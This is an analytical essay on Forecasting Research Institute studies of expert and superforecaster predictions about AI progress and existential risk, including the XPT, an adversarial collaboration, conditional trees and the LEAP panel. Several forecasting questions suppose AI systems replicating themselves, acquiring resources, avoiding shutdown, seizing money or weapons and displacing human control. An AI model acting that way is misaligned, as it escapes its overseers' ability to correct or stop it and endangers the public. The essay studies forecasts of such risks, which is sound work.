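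Part of the hydrogen error may be due to events after the forecasts. According to REGlobal's summary of a US Department of Energy report, estimates of the cost of clean hydrogen rose after March 2023, with the largest rise for electrolysis, which uses electricity to split water.

The experts were closer than the superforecasters on all four AI questions but further off on both climate questions. Superforecasters expected less change than experts did on these questions, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. If that pattern held across the other questions, the overall tie is partly due to which questions were asked. More questions about AI might have put the experts ahead, and more about climate technology might have favoured the superforecasters.

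### Does short-term accuracy go with a view of long-term risk?

AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%. A record of accuracy could give officials a reason to prefer one estimate to the other. If the people who forecast best over three years also tended to agree about 2100, their view would deserve more weight. FRI therefore ranked participants by their accuracy on the resolved questions, divided them into four equal groups, and compared the groups' median estimates of each risk by 2100.

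FRI found no consistent relationship between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their risk estimates. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The test could easily have missed a connection between accuracy and views of risk, so this result does not show that the two are unrelated. FRI's chart puts a 95% bootstrap interval around the median for each quarter of participants. If FRI used all 169 participants, each quarter had about 42 people, and a 95% interval for the median of 42 answers runs roughly from the 15th lowest answer to the 28th. On extinction, where individual answers can differ by factors of ten or a hundred, that interval may be wide.

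The intervals also don't account for the luck of which questions had resolved. The three benchmarks and the Olympiad all depended on the progress of large language models, so a person who misjudged that progress would probably get all four wrong. When errors on *n* questions have an average correlation of *ρ*, the questions provide as much information about a forecaster's average accuracy as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) unrelated questions would. Nobody knows the true correlation, but at 0.1, 38 questions would be equivalent to about eight unrelated ones, and at 0.2, to between four and five. Many participants will also have answered fewer than 38.

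A ranking that rests on so little evidence can hide a real relationship. Suppose forecasting skill has a correlation of 0.4 with low estimates of risk, but only a tenth of the variation in participants' scores comes from skill and the rest from luck. FRI should then expect to see a correlation of 0.4 × √0.1, or about 0.13. Among 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so FRI could not have distinguished this one from zero.

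The experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions, which are arguably the most important here, but the size of their advantage again depends on correlation. If the four AI results were unrelated, the experts' probabilities make the whole set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' probabilities do. If all four reflected a single surprise, the ratio is only between two and four.

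Even a large ratio would favour the experts only on how fast AI improves, not on how dangerous it is. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of existing by 2070, and AI experts gave it 20%. But even assuming AGI would exist by then, superforecasters had put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at only 1%. A superforecaster could therefore accept having been badly wrong about benchmarks and still think extinction very unlikely.

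### The questions due in 2030

Many more XPT questions resolve in 2030, so FRI will be able to repeat the test with forecasts made about eight years ahead. That is closer to the horizon that matters, but still far short of 2100.

One question asks whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The median forecast was 1% among superforecasters and 9% among five AI experts. Hadshar gives a median of 3% for the dozen or so experts from all fields who answered.

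Both groups expected Bostrom not to affirm that AGI exists, so if he doesn't, the result would barely help to show which group forecast better. The superforecasters' forecast of 1% would get a Brier score of 0.0001 and the AI experts' 9% would get 0.0081, and the superforecasters would have given that outcome only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did. If he does affirm it, the result would be much stronger evidence. Both scores would be poor, at 0.98 and 0.83, but the AI experts would have given that outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did.

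A "yes" from Bostrom would also need careful interpretation, because it would depend on what he means by AGI. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that he would say by 2050 that AGI exists, higher than the 13% chance they gave in the later survey that AGI would exist by 2070. They may have expected Bostrom to use a less demanding definition than the survey's, or they may have been inconsistent.

Another question asks when a single "advanced AI" system will meet four conditions. It must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine, answer questions well across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' 90% range for the date ran from 2035 to 2120, and the AI experts' from 2029 to 2100. If a system met all four conditions in 2030, the date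 would fall outside the superforecasters' range and just inside the experts'. The absence of such a system would be weaker evidence about the forecasts, since AI companies may have little reason to train one system to do all four things.

Superforecasters expected both slower AI progress and smaller economic effects than the experts did. FRI will test the economic part of this disagreement by checking forecasts of US spending on computing research, labor force participation in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. If AI keeps exceeding forecasts on tests while these figures hardly change, the superforecasters will have been wrong about what AI can do but closer than the experts on how quickly it changes the economy.

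The climate questions due in 2030 include the cost of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon captured from the air. If both reach the levels that participants expected for 2024, participants will have been wrong mainly about timing. If both are still far from those levels, participants will have misjudged the technologies themselves.

Some of the 2030 questions cannot show whether superforecasters or experts were more accurate. Both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each, so they will score about the same whatever the count is. The questions about AI catastrophe will reveal little if none occurs. According to Forecasting Research Institute figures, superforecasters put the chance of one by 2030 at 0.01% and AI experts put it at 0.35%. That is a 35-fold difference, but the probability superforecasters gave to no catastrophe was only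 about 0.3% higher than the experts' probability.

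## The study that paired people worried about AI with sceptics

FRI's researchers chose the XPT's questions themselves, and few of those still open can show who is right about the danger from AI. In its next project on the subject, FRI asked people who disagreed to look for better questions together. During April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics debated which events before 2030 would change their minds about the risk by 2100. FRI's report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), calls this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published a version as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

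### Who took part

All 11 sceptics came from the XPT, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, FRI wanted people likely to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. It began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Several of the people it chose also had strong forecasting records.

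FRI chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between the two groups doesn't show how far experts and superforecasters differ in general. The study could only show whether the gap would shrink and why it persisted.

FRI asked participants for three to ten hours of work a week over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both tried to summarise the other's view and suggest cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls, and most of the remaining discussion was on an online forum. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, on why AI could make this the most important century in history, and most of them attended three question sessions with AI risk experts. Rosenberg and colleagues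 mention no matching course of sceptical reading for the concerned group, so the study was a better test of whether sceptics would change their minds than of whether worried people would.

### The forecasts before and after

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world's yearly output fell below $1 trillion, or its population below 1 million, before 2100 and stayed there for at least a million years. One sceptic worked out that this fall in output, of more than 99%, implied the deaths of at least 85% of humanity.

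| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

After two months the highest forecast among the sceptics was still below the lowest in the concerned group. The sceptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they became more worried as a group. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

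Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited how governments and society were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and these participants might have made the same change without joining the study. One sceptic saw about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. Anyone who expects to raise a forecast later should raise it now, so the sceptic eventually moved from one in 100 million to one in a million.

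FRI also asked about a milder outcome, in which AI kills more than 60% of the world's people within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, so they disagreed about much more than whether a few people would survive. Rosenberg and colleagues describe these forecasts as closer together than those for existential catastrophe. The ratio between the medians is smaller, at 32 rather than about 170, but the gap is wider, at 31 percentage points rather than 20.

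Some critics of the XPT had suspected that superforecasters never properly heard the case for worry. To check this, FRI asked participants at the end to list the best three arguments on each side, and it judged that both groups could summarise their opponents well. A reader who commented on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The omission matters because this argument reverses one of the sceptics' main claims, that extinction would require many things to go wrong.

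Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence that the two sides understood each other "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems fairer, because FRI judged the summaries itself and did not ask participants whether the other side had understood their views.

### What would count as an AI takeover

The largest disagreement about timing arose when FRI asked in what year, if ever, participants would agree that AI "has displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

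Yet both groups expected very capable AI much sooner. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically important fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Sceptics expected a long delay between AI reaching this level and a loss of human control. They argued that some important tasks would still need people, that physical abilities would develop more slowly than mental ones, and that society might choose not to use the technology widely. Their median probability that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used was 20.4%, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

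The wording of the question about power makes the 405-year difference hard to interpret. One reader asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people followed the advice of AI systems that truly served their interests, gradually turned themselves into artificial intelligences, or carefully chose AI successors to control their resources. Some sceptics also expected humans and AI to merge in ways that FRI's questions did not cleanly cover, and some participants did not think displacement would necessarily be bad. People could therefore give different dates for the same expected future, or agree on a date but disagree about whether the outcome would be good. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that their definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

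Like the XPT's definition of extinction, the study's definition of existential catastrophe excludes takeovers that many people survive. The most worried participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to a takeover without extinction, which they gave a 10% chance. This change appears in the table above as a fall in risk, although the participant was hardly more hopeful than before.

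The two groups' forecasts were closer when FRI asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The concerned group's median chance of at least one of these happening in the next thousand years was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. The concerned group placed most of this risk before 2100 (35%, against the sceptics' 7.6%), while the sceptics placed the largest share after 2200 (20%, against 1%). Rosenberg and colleagues regard this as substantial agreement, but the totals combine very different outcomes. For one of them, powerful AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the concerned group's median was 12% and the sceptics' was about 0.02%.

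### How to measure a crux

FRI wanted questions whose answers would greatly change participants' minds on average, so it considered how likely each event was as well as how much it would change their minds. People often call an event a crux based only on theSIZE of that change, however unlikely the event is. For each event, FRI asked participants for the probability that it would happen by 2030 and for their estimate of AI risk if it did. It then calculated what their estimate must be if the event did not happen.

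Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, which would raise her estimate to 28%. If that doesn't happen, her estimate must fall to 15.7%, because her two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her present one (0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%). Her estimate would therefore rise by 8 points or fall by 4.3, an average change of 5.6 points when weighted by the same probabilities.

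FRI measured these movements on a logarithmic scale because it thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The size of a move from probability *p* to probability *q* is

*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

With base-10 logarithms, Alice's upward move has a size of 0.00797 and her downward move 0.00267. Weighting each by its probability gives 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045. FRI calls this the question's value of information. If Alice could learn for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, the value would be 0.217, so her crux has about 2% of the value of certainty.

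A question has no value if its answer would not change a forecast. For example, in *adversarial collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public data and code for the study, a participant called Eve gives a 15% chance to a wave of serious AI-assisted cyberattacks, but puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 3% whether or not the attacks happen.

A second measure, the value of discrimination, shows whether the answer to a question would bring two people's forecasts closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. Their crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication,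 acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

If testers reach that conclusion, Blake's forecast would be 0.22% and Yael's 30.5%, widening the gap to 30.3 points. If they do not, Blake's would be 0.196% and Yael's 19.4%, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points. Blake put the probability of that finding at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, which FRI combined into 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points, apparently because they calculated a 5.35% reduction on the logarithmic scale and applied it to the gap in percentage points.

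Even this small gain depends on using Blake's estimate of how likely the finding is. By Yael's probabilities, her average future estimate equals her present one, as any consistent forecaster's must. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake's lower probability gives more weight to the case in which testers find nothing and Yael becomes less worried.

### The cruxes they found

FRI and the participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting on each of 33 of the resulting questions, and about an hour on each of four more detailed ones. The table shows some of the most informative questions, along with one about mathematics. Each figure is a separate group median, so the figures in a row may not match any one person's forecasts. "Alignment" is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

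| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Concerned: risk if not | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Sceptics: risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of AI risk | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
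| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| The XPT superforecasters' median for AI risk reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters give a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.1% |

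Among questions due by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The question about alignment researchers scored 2.4% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and zero for the median sceptic. The question about superforecasters scored 1.2% for the median sceptic and 0.4% for the median concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would probably take a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign that important new evidence had appeared, and were not planning simply to copy their peers.

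The METR question would do the most to reduce disagreement between the groups. Counting its quick and detailed versions together, it was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. But learning the answer would remove only about 5% of the disagreement for the median pair. The best of the other questions, about a sudden hundredfold fall in the computing power AI needs, would remove 1.4%. Several answers together might remove more, but FRI did not ask participants about combinations.

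Part of the reason is that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it above 1%, so the average movement has to be small. Another is that the groups wanted to know about different things, the concerned group mostly about alignment and the sceptics about lethal technology and real examples of AI seeking power.

Some answers would probably widen the disagreement between people. The median pair on the question about alignment researchers was Riley, who put the risk at 30%, and Claire, who put it at one in a billion. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to about 34% if they did not, while Claire's would not change. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to become less worried, so the pair's expected disagreement grows by about a tenth.

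Several popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. Neither group's median forecast would change if the US economy grew by an average of at least 4% a year until 2030, or if a law required AI systems to be tested before release. FRI also asked how likely world output was to grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, but participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten thought it would suggest higher risk, eight lower risk, and four neither. Some took it as evidence that people could control powerful AI, and others as evidence that dangerous AI was near.

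The mathematics question was also a weak crux. Participants forecast whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2030. The sceptics thought this twice as likely as the concerned group did, though both groups thought it unlikely. According to the conditional forecasts, such a solution would hardly change the sceptics' estimate of the risk and would slightly lower the concerned group's.

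The study contains some evidence that people won't respond to events as they predicted. When FRI gave the concerned group about ten minutes to consider two increasingly destructive AI disasters before 2030, their median forecast of the risk if those disasters happened was 37%. When they had about an hour, it was 17%, which meant they now treated the disasters as a reason to worry less rather than more. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies would barely affect their forecasts, yet some lowered their forecasts during the project because of policymakers' interest in AI. With only 11 people in each group, most of the ranking of questions below the top few could be due to chance. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that people who disagree often see the world in different ways, in which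 case a shared list of events may miss what matters most to each of them.

### Conditional trees

From May 2022 to October 2023, FRI ran a companion study on how to find informative questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each person first estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 by 2100. The interviewer then asked for events that the person thought were at least 10% likely and that would change this estimate considerably.

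The questions formed a tree because that 10% could depend on an earlier event. An expert might think it very unlikely today that developers will have to destroy an AI system that seizes money or weapons, but quite likely if AI systems have already cut large numbers of people off from their bank accounts or their right to vote. The question about destroying an AI system can then follow the question about people being cut off, with a new estimate of extinction risk for each possible answer. One tree in the study covers AI-caused exclusion of this kind by 2030, an attempt to shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050, and the absence of an aligned AI of human-like ability by 2070.

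McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviews into 75 questions and had eight superforecasters judge how much each answer would change their view of extinction risk. They then compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten popular questions. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference. For questions due between 2050 and 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but that result could be due to chance.

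The best question from the interviews, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 without an effective response, was worth 6.3% of the maximum. The best of the popular questions, about whether a project to align highly advanced AI would succeed, was worth 0.28%. A larger share of the interview questions were about harm from AI (20%, compared with 7% on the platforms) and alignment (20%, compared with 12%), and a smaller share were about how fast AI would advance.

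The comparison was not quite even, because the experts had been trying to think of signs of extinction risk, while people on forecasting platforms often choose questions because the events matter or are interesting to predict. Low scores therefore don't mean that the popular questions were poor choices for that purpose. The scores also come from only eight people, most of whom thought extinction from AI very unlikely, and experts might have ranked the questions differently. As in the adversarial collaboration, experts put more weight on alignment, and superforecasters on concrete harm.

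The method is also labour-intensive, since it took more than 20 long interviews and a lot of work to write the questions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews with one or two questions each, or using language models for part of the work. FRI has put some of the best questions online for anyone to forecast. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) includes the extinction question, four of the most informative earlier events, and four pairs of conditional questions that link them.

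## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and its first forecasts

In June 2025 FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the US public about once a month for at least three years. FRI's earlier tournament and debates each questioned a fixed group of people over a few months. FRI published results from the first three survey rounds, which it calls waves, on 10 November 2025.

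*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that policymakers regularly consult experts about AI but lack structured, quantitative evidence of what experts as a group believe. Most earlier surveys of AI experts drew on authors at computer science conferences, ran only once and rewarded people for taking part, not for accuracy. The panel's designers wanted precise forecasts from the kinds of people officials would consult, and a record of how those forecasts change. They also hope to learn which participants forecast best.

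### Who is on the panel

The panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, mostly at think tanks. It also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The expert total counts everyone who completed at least one of the first three survey waves, so each wave had fewer experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

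FRI recruited the experts mainly from published lists. It invited highly cited AI researchers and economists, contributors to leading AI models, technical staff at well-funded AI companies, and researchers at think tanks. Twelve people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI took part. Participants could also recommend others, and FRI asked for two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

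Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 people on FRI's full list of candidates took part, which could bias the forecasts if those who accepted think differently from those who did not. About 28% of the respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people invited, and only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18%. To correct for this, FRI gives more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. The weighting usually did not change the experts' median, and the largest shift on any forecast was about 0.4 standard deviations.

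That is good evidence that the results are not due to the over-representation of effective altruists. But weighting can only correct for traits that FRI measured, such as age, experience and employer. If researchers who think AI forecasts are worthless tended to decline the invitation, the weighted results would still under-represent them. The public sample has a similar limit, because it consists largely of people who had worked hard on earlier FRI studies. Weighting them to match the US population by age, income and party does not make their interest in forecasting typical.

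### Questions, pay and scoring

Each wave has five or six questions on a theme. The first three waves covered AI progress in general, AI in science, and AI's adoption and social effects. The fourth covered AI research and development, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

Participants forecast a probability on some questions and a quantity on others. For most quantities, they give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. An expert whose 25th percentile is 9% thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the true figure will be 9% or lower. FRI's headline forecasts are usually the median of the experts' 50th percentiles.

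Participants work alone because debate in the XPT had resolved few disagreements. FRI shows them background information and recent data for each question. This saves time, but Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the forecasts less independent, since everyone starts from the same figures.

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of 12 surveys, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters receive half as much, and members of the public receive $8 per survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. At these median times, experts earn roughly $227 an hour and superforecasters $56.

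FRI also plans to award prizes for accuracy, using the Brier score for probabilities and squared error for single estimates. For percentiles, it will use a rule that penalises errors in one direction more than in the other. Suppose an expert gives 9% as her 25th percentile. If the true figure is 5%, her forecast was four points too high and the penalty is 0.75 × 4 = 3. If it is 13%, her forecast was four points too low and the penalty is 0.25 × 4 = 1. Because the penalty for guessing too high is three times as large, she does best by giving the figure that she thinks the truth has a 75% chance of exceeding.

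FRI will resolve questions with published data where it can, such as company reports or employment statistics. Where no data exist, it will ask the panel for its best estimate when the question falls due. It also plans to repeat some questions each year and to test again whether accurate short-run forecasters hold different views of the long run. The XPT had too few resolved questions to settle this.

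Participants wrote 1.7 million words of rationales in the first three waves, more than 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters. FRI awards prizes for the best rationales, using both people and language models as judges, and keeps the criteria secret so that participants can't tailor their rationales to them.

### What the experts expected

The table gives the median expert's forecasts on some of the main questions. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. Its figures are forecasts of the best score by any AI model. A dash marks a figure that does not apply or a date FRI did not ask about.

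| Measure | Starting figure | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours in which people use generative AI | about 4% | 18% | – |
| Share of US electricity used by AI | 1% | 7% | 12% |
| US adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% | 30% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 0.27% | 20% | – |
| FrontierMath problems solved | 19% | 75% | – |
| Yearly private investment in AI worldwide | $130 billion | $260 billion | – |
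| Chance that AI has solved, or substantially helped to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | – | 20% | 60% |

The forecast for work hours shows how much the background figures might matter. FRI told participants that the starting figure was 2%, but a later version of the source study gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of about 4%. Experts who multiplied the starting figure by an expected growth rate might have forecast well above 18% if they had seen the later estimate.

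On electricity, experts with high forecasts pointed to the spending plans that AI companies had announced. Those with low forecasts pointed to permits, transmission lines and water for cooling, and some expected companies to build their data centres abroad. On companionship, experts who expected wide adoption cited widespread loneliness. One sceptic said that about a quarter of US adults go to therapy, and so expected demand for AI companions to level off at a similar share.

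The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Only one had been solved when FRI asked the experts about them. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one. One expert with a low forecast cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about any of them.

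Part of this disagreement came from how participants interpreted the question. Some counted AI as substantial help if it meaningfully sped up human work, while others required a contribution that people probably could not have made without AI. Many of those with low forecasts also thought a success by 2027 or 2030 was almost impossible because the institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, though the question asked about a solution rather than an award.

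The median expert also expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. "White-collar" here means six occupations: software developers, human resources specialists, financial managers, lawyers, public relations specialists and architects. Software developers made up more than a third of the total in 2024, so the forecast depends heavily on one occupation that AI might affect unusually early. FRI asked only how many jobs there would be, not how many AI would create or destroy.

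### Uncertainty and disagreement

A wide spread of forecasts can arise in two ways. Each expert may be unsure, or each may be fairly sure of a different answer. To separate the two, FRI fits a curve to each person's three percentiles and combines the curves into one distribution. The variance of this distribution, a measure of its spread, is the sum of two parts:

total variance = average variance of each person's own forecast + variance of people's average forecasts.

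Suppose three experts expect AI to help with 10%, 20% and 30% of work hours on average, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The variance within each forecast is 8² = 64. The variance between the three averages is (10² + 0² + 10²) / 3, or about 67. Individual uncertainty therefore accounts for 49% of the total variance and disagreement for 51%.

Murphy and colleagues found the same shares among the experts across all the questions that allowed the calculation, though the balance varied by question. Individual uncertainty accounted for 53% for work hours in 2030 and 41% for the share of new drug sales from AI-discovered drugs in the same year. It averaged only 37% among the public, so disagreement was relatively more important for them.

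This means an official can't rely on one expert's range. If individual uncertainty accounts for about half the variance, a typical expert's range is only about 70% as wide as the panel's, because width grows with the square root of variance. The figures for the extremes are less reliable because FRI didn't ask for forecasts below the 25th percentile or above the 75th and had to assume the shape of the distribution there.

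### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Murphy and colleagues compared the experts' forecasts with those of the public and superforecasters on 68 items where it was clear whether a higher or lower number meant faster AI progress. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of them and more on 21%, with no statistically significant difference on the rest. Superforecasters expected less progress than the experts on 26% and more on 4%, with no significant difference on 69%.

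FRI concludes that experts and superforecasters largely agree. That is fair for most questions, but the percentages exaggerate the contrast with the public, because there were only 60 superforecasters and a difference had to be bigger to count as significant. Another of FRI's measures depends less on group size. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen expert expects faster progress than a random member of the public about 58% of the time, and faster progress than a random superforecaster about 55% of the time.

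The groups' forecasts differed widely on some questions. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the public expected 12% and superforecasters 8%. Experts with high forecasts noted that Waymo, the leading operator, was more than doubling its service each year. Experts with low forecasts doubted that success in Phoenix would carry over to Boston or New York. Superforecasters were the most optimistic about AI drug discovery, expecting drugs discovered by AI to make up 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with 25% among experts and 15% among the public.

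Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone. But each group is small, so the comparisons could easily have missed moderate differences.

The panel's first three waves covered AI's capabilities, adoption and effect on society, but not catastrophe or extinction, so they don't show whether the XPT's eightfold gap on extinction has closed. Even in the XPT, the experts and superforecasters disagreed less about how fast AI would progress than about how dangerous it would be.

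### Three scenarios for 2030

The broadest question in the first wave described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. FRI asked what AI could do, not how widely people would use it. An ability counted only if AI could do the task about as reliably as a human professional and for no more than the professional's pay. The table summarises the descriptions.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
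|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Capable assistant | Effective collaborator | Rivals or surpasses the best human minds |
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a good PhD student, but breakthroughs still come from people | Automated labs with human assistants make fast but incremental advances | Shortens years of research to months or even days and creates cancer cures tailored to the patient |
| Software | Does about half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | Does almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | Outperforms every human freelancer |
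| Writing | Decent short stories, but novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that publishers would release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Business and personal tasks | Handles well-defined tasks of up to an hour and books a family holiday | Runs projects lasting several days, with budgets and suppliers | Runs a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive |
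| Cars | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers and can go off-road |
| Home robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home as well as most people | Work in any home in the world and also fix the plumbing |

Experts on average gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The public gave 26% to rapid progress, slightly more than the experts, although it expected less progress on most other questions.

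### The correction

Those percentages are the experts' forecasts of what share of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress. They are not probabilities for the scenarios themselves, although FRI wrote when it published the results that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem, and the blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through its consequences. titotal distinguished three questions:

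- How likely is rapid progress? The main text of the report presented the answers this way.
- How likely is the panel to choose "rapid"? A footnote described the question in roughly these terms.
- What share of panelists will choose "rapid"? This is what FRI asked.

The answers can differ a lot even if everyone reasons perfectly. In titotal's example, an expert puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of settling on "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance of doing so if it isn't. Her answer to the second question should be 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

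On the third question, her best answer depends on the scoring rule and can differ from the 23% chance she gives rapid progress. Suppose she expects 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. The average share she expects is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%, which is her best answer under the squared-error scoring FRI planned to use. Under absolute-error scoring, her best answer would be 20%, because she thinks that outcome more likely than not.

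Reversing the arithmetic shows that the published figure reveals little about how likely experts think rapid progress is. An expert with these expectations of the panel who answered 23% would put the probability of rapid progress at only about 5%. If she instead expected 70% of panelists to choose "rapid" when progress was rapid and 5% when it was not, the same answer would imply a probability of about 28%. Her answer would equal her probability if she expected every panelist to choose correctly.

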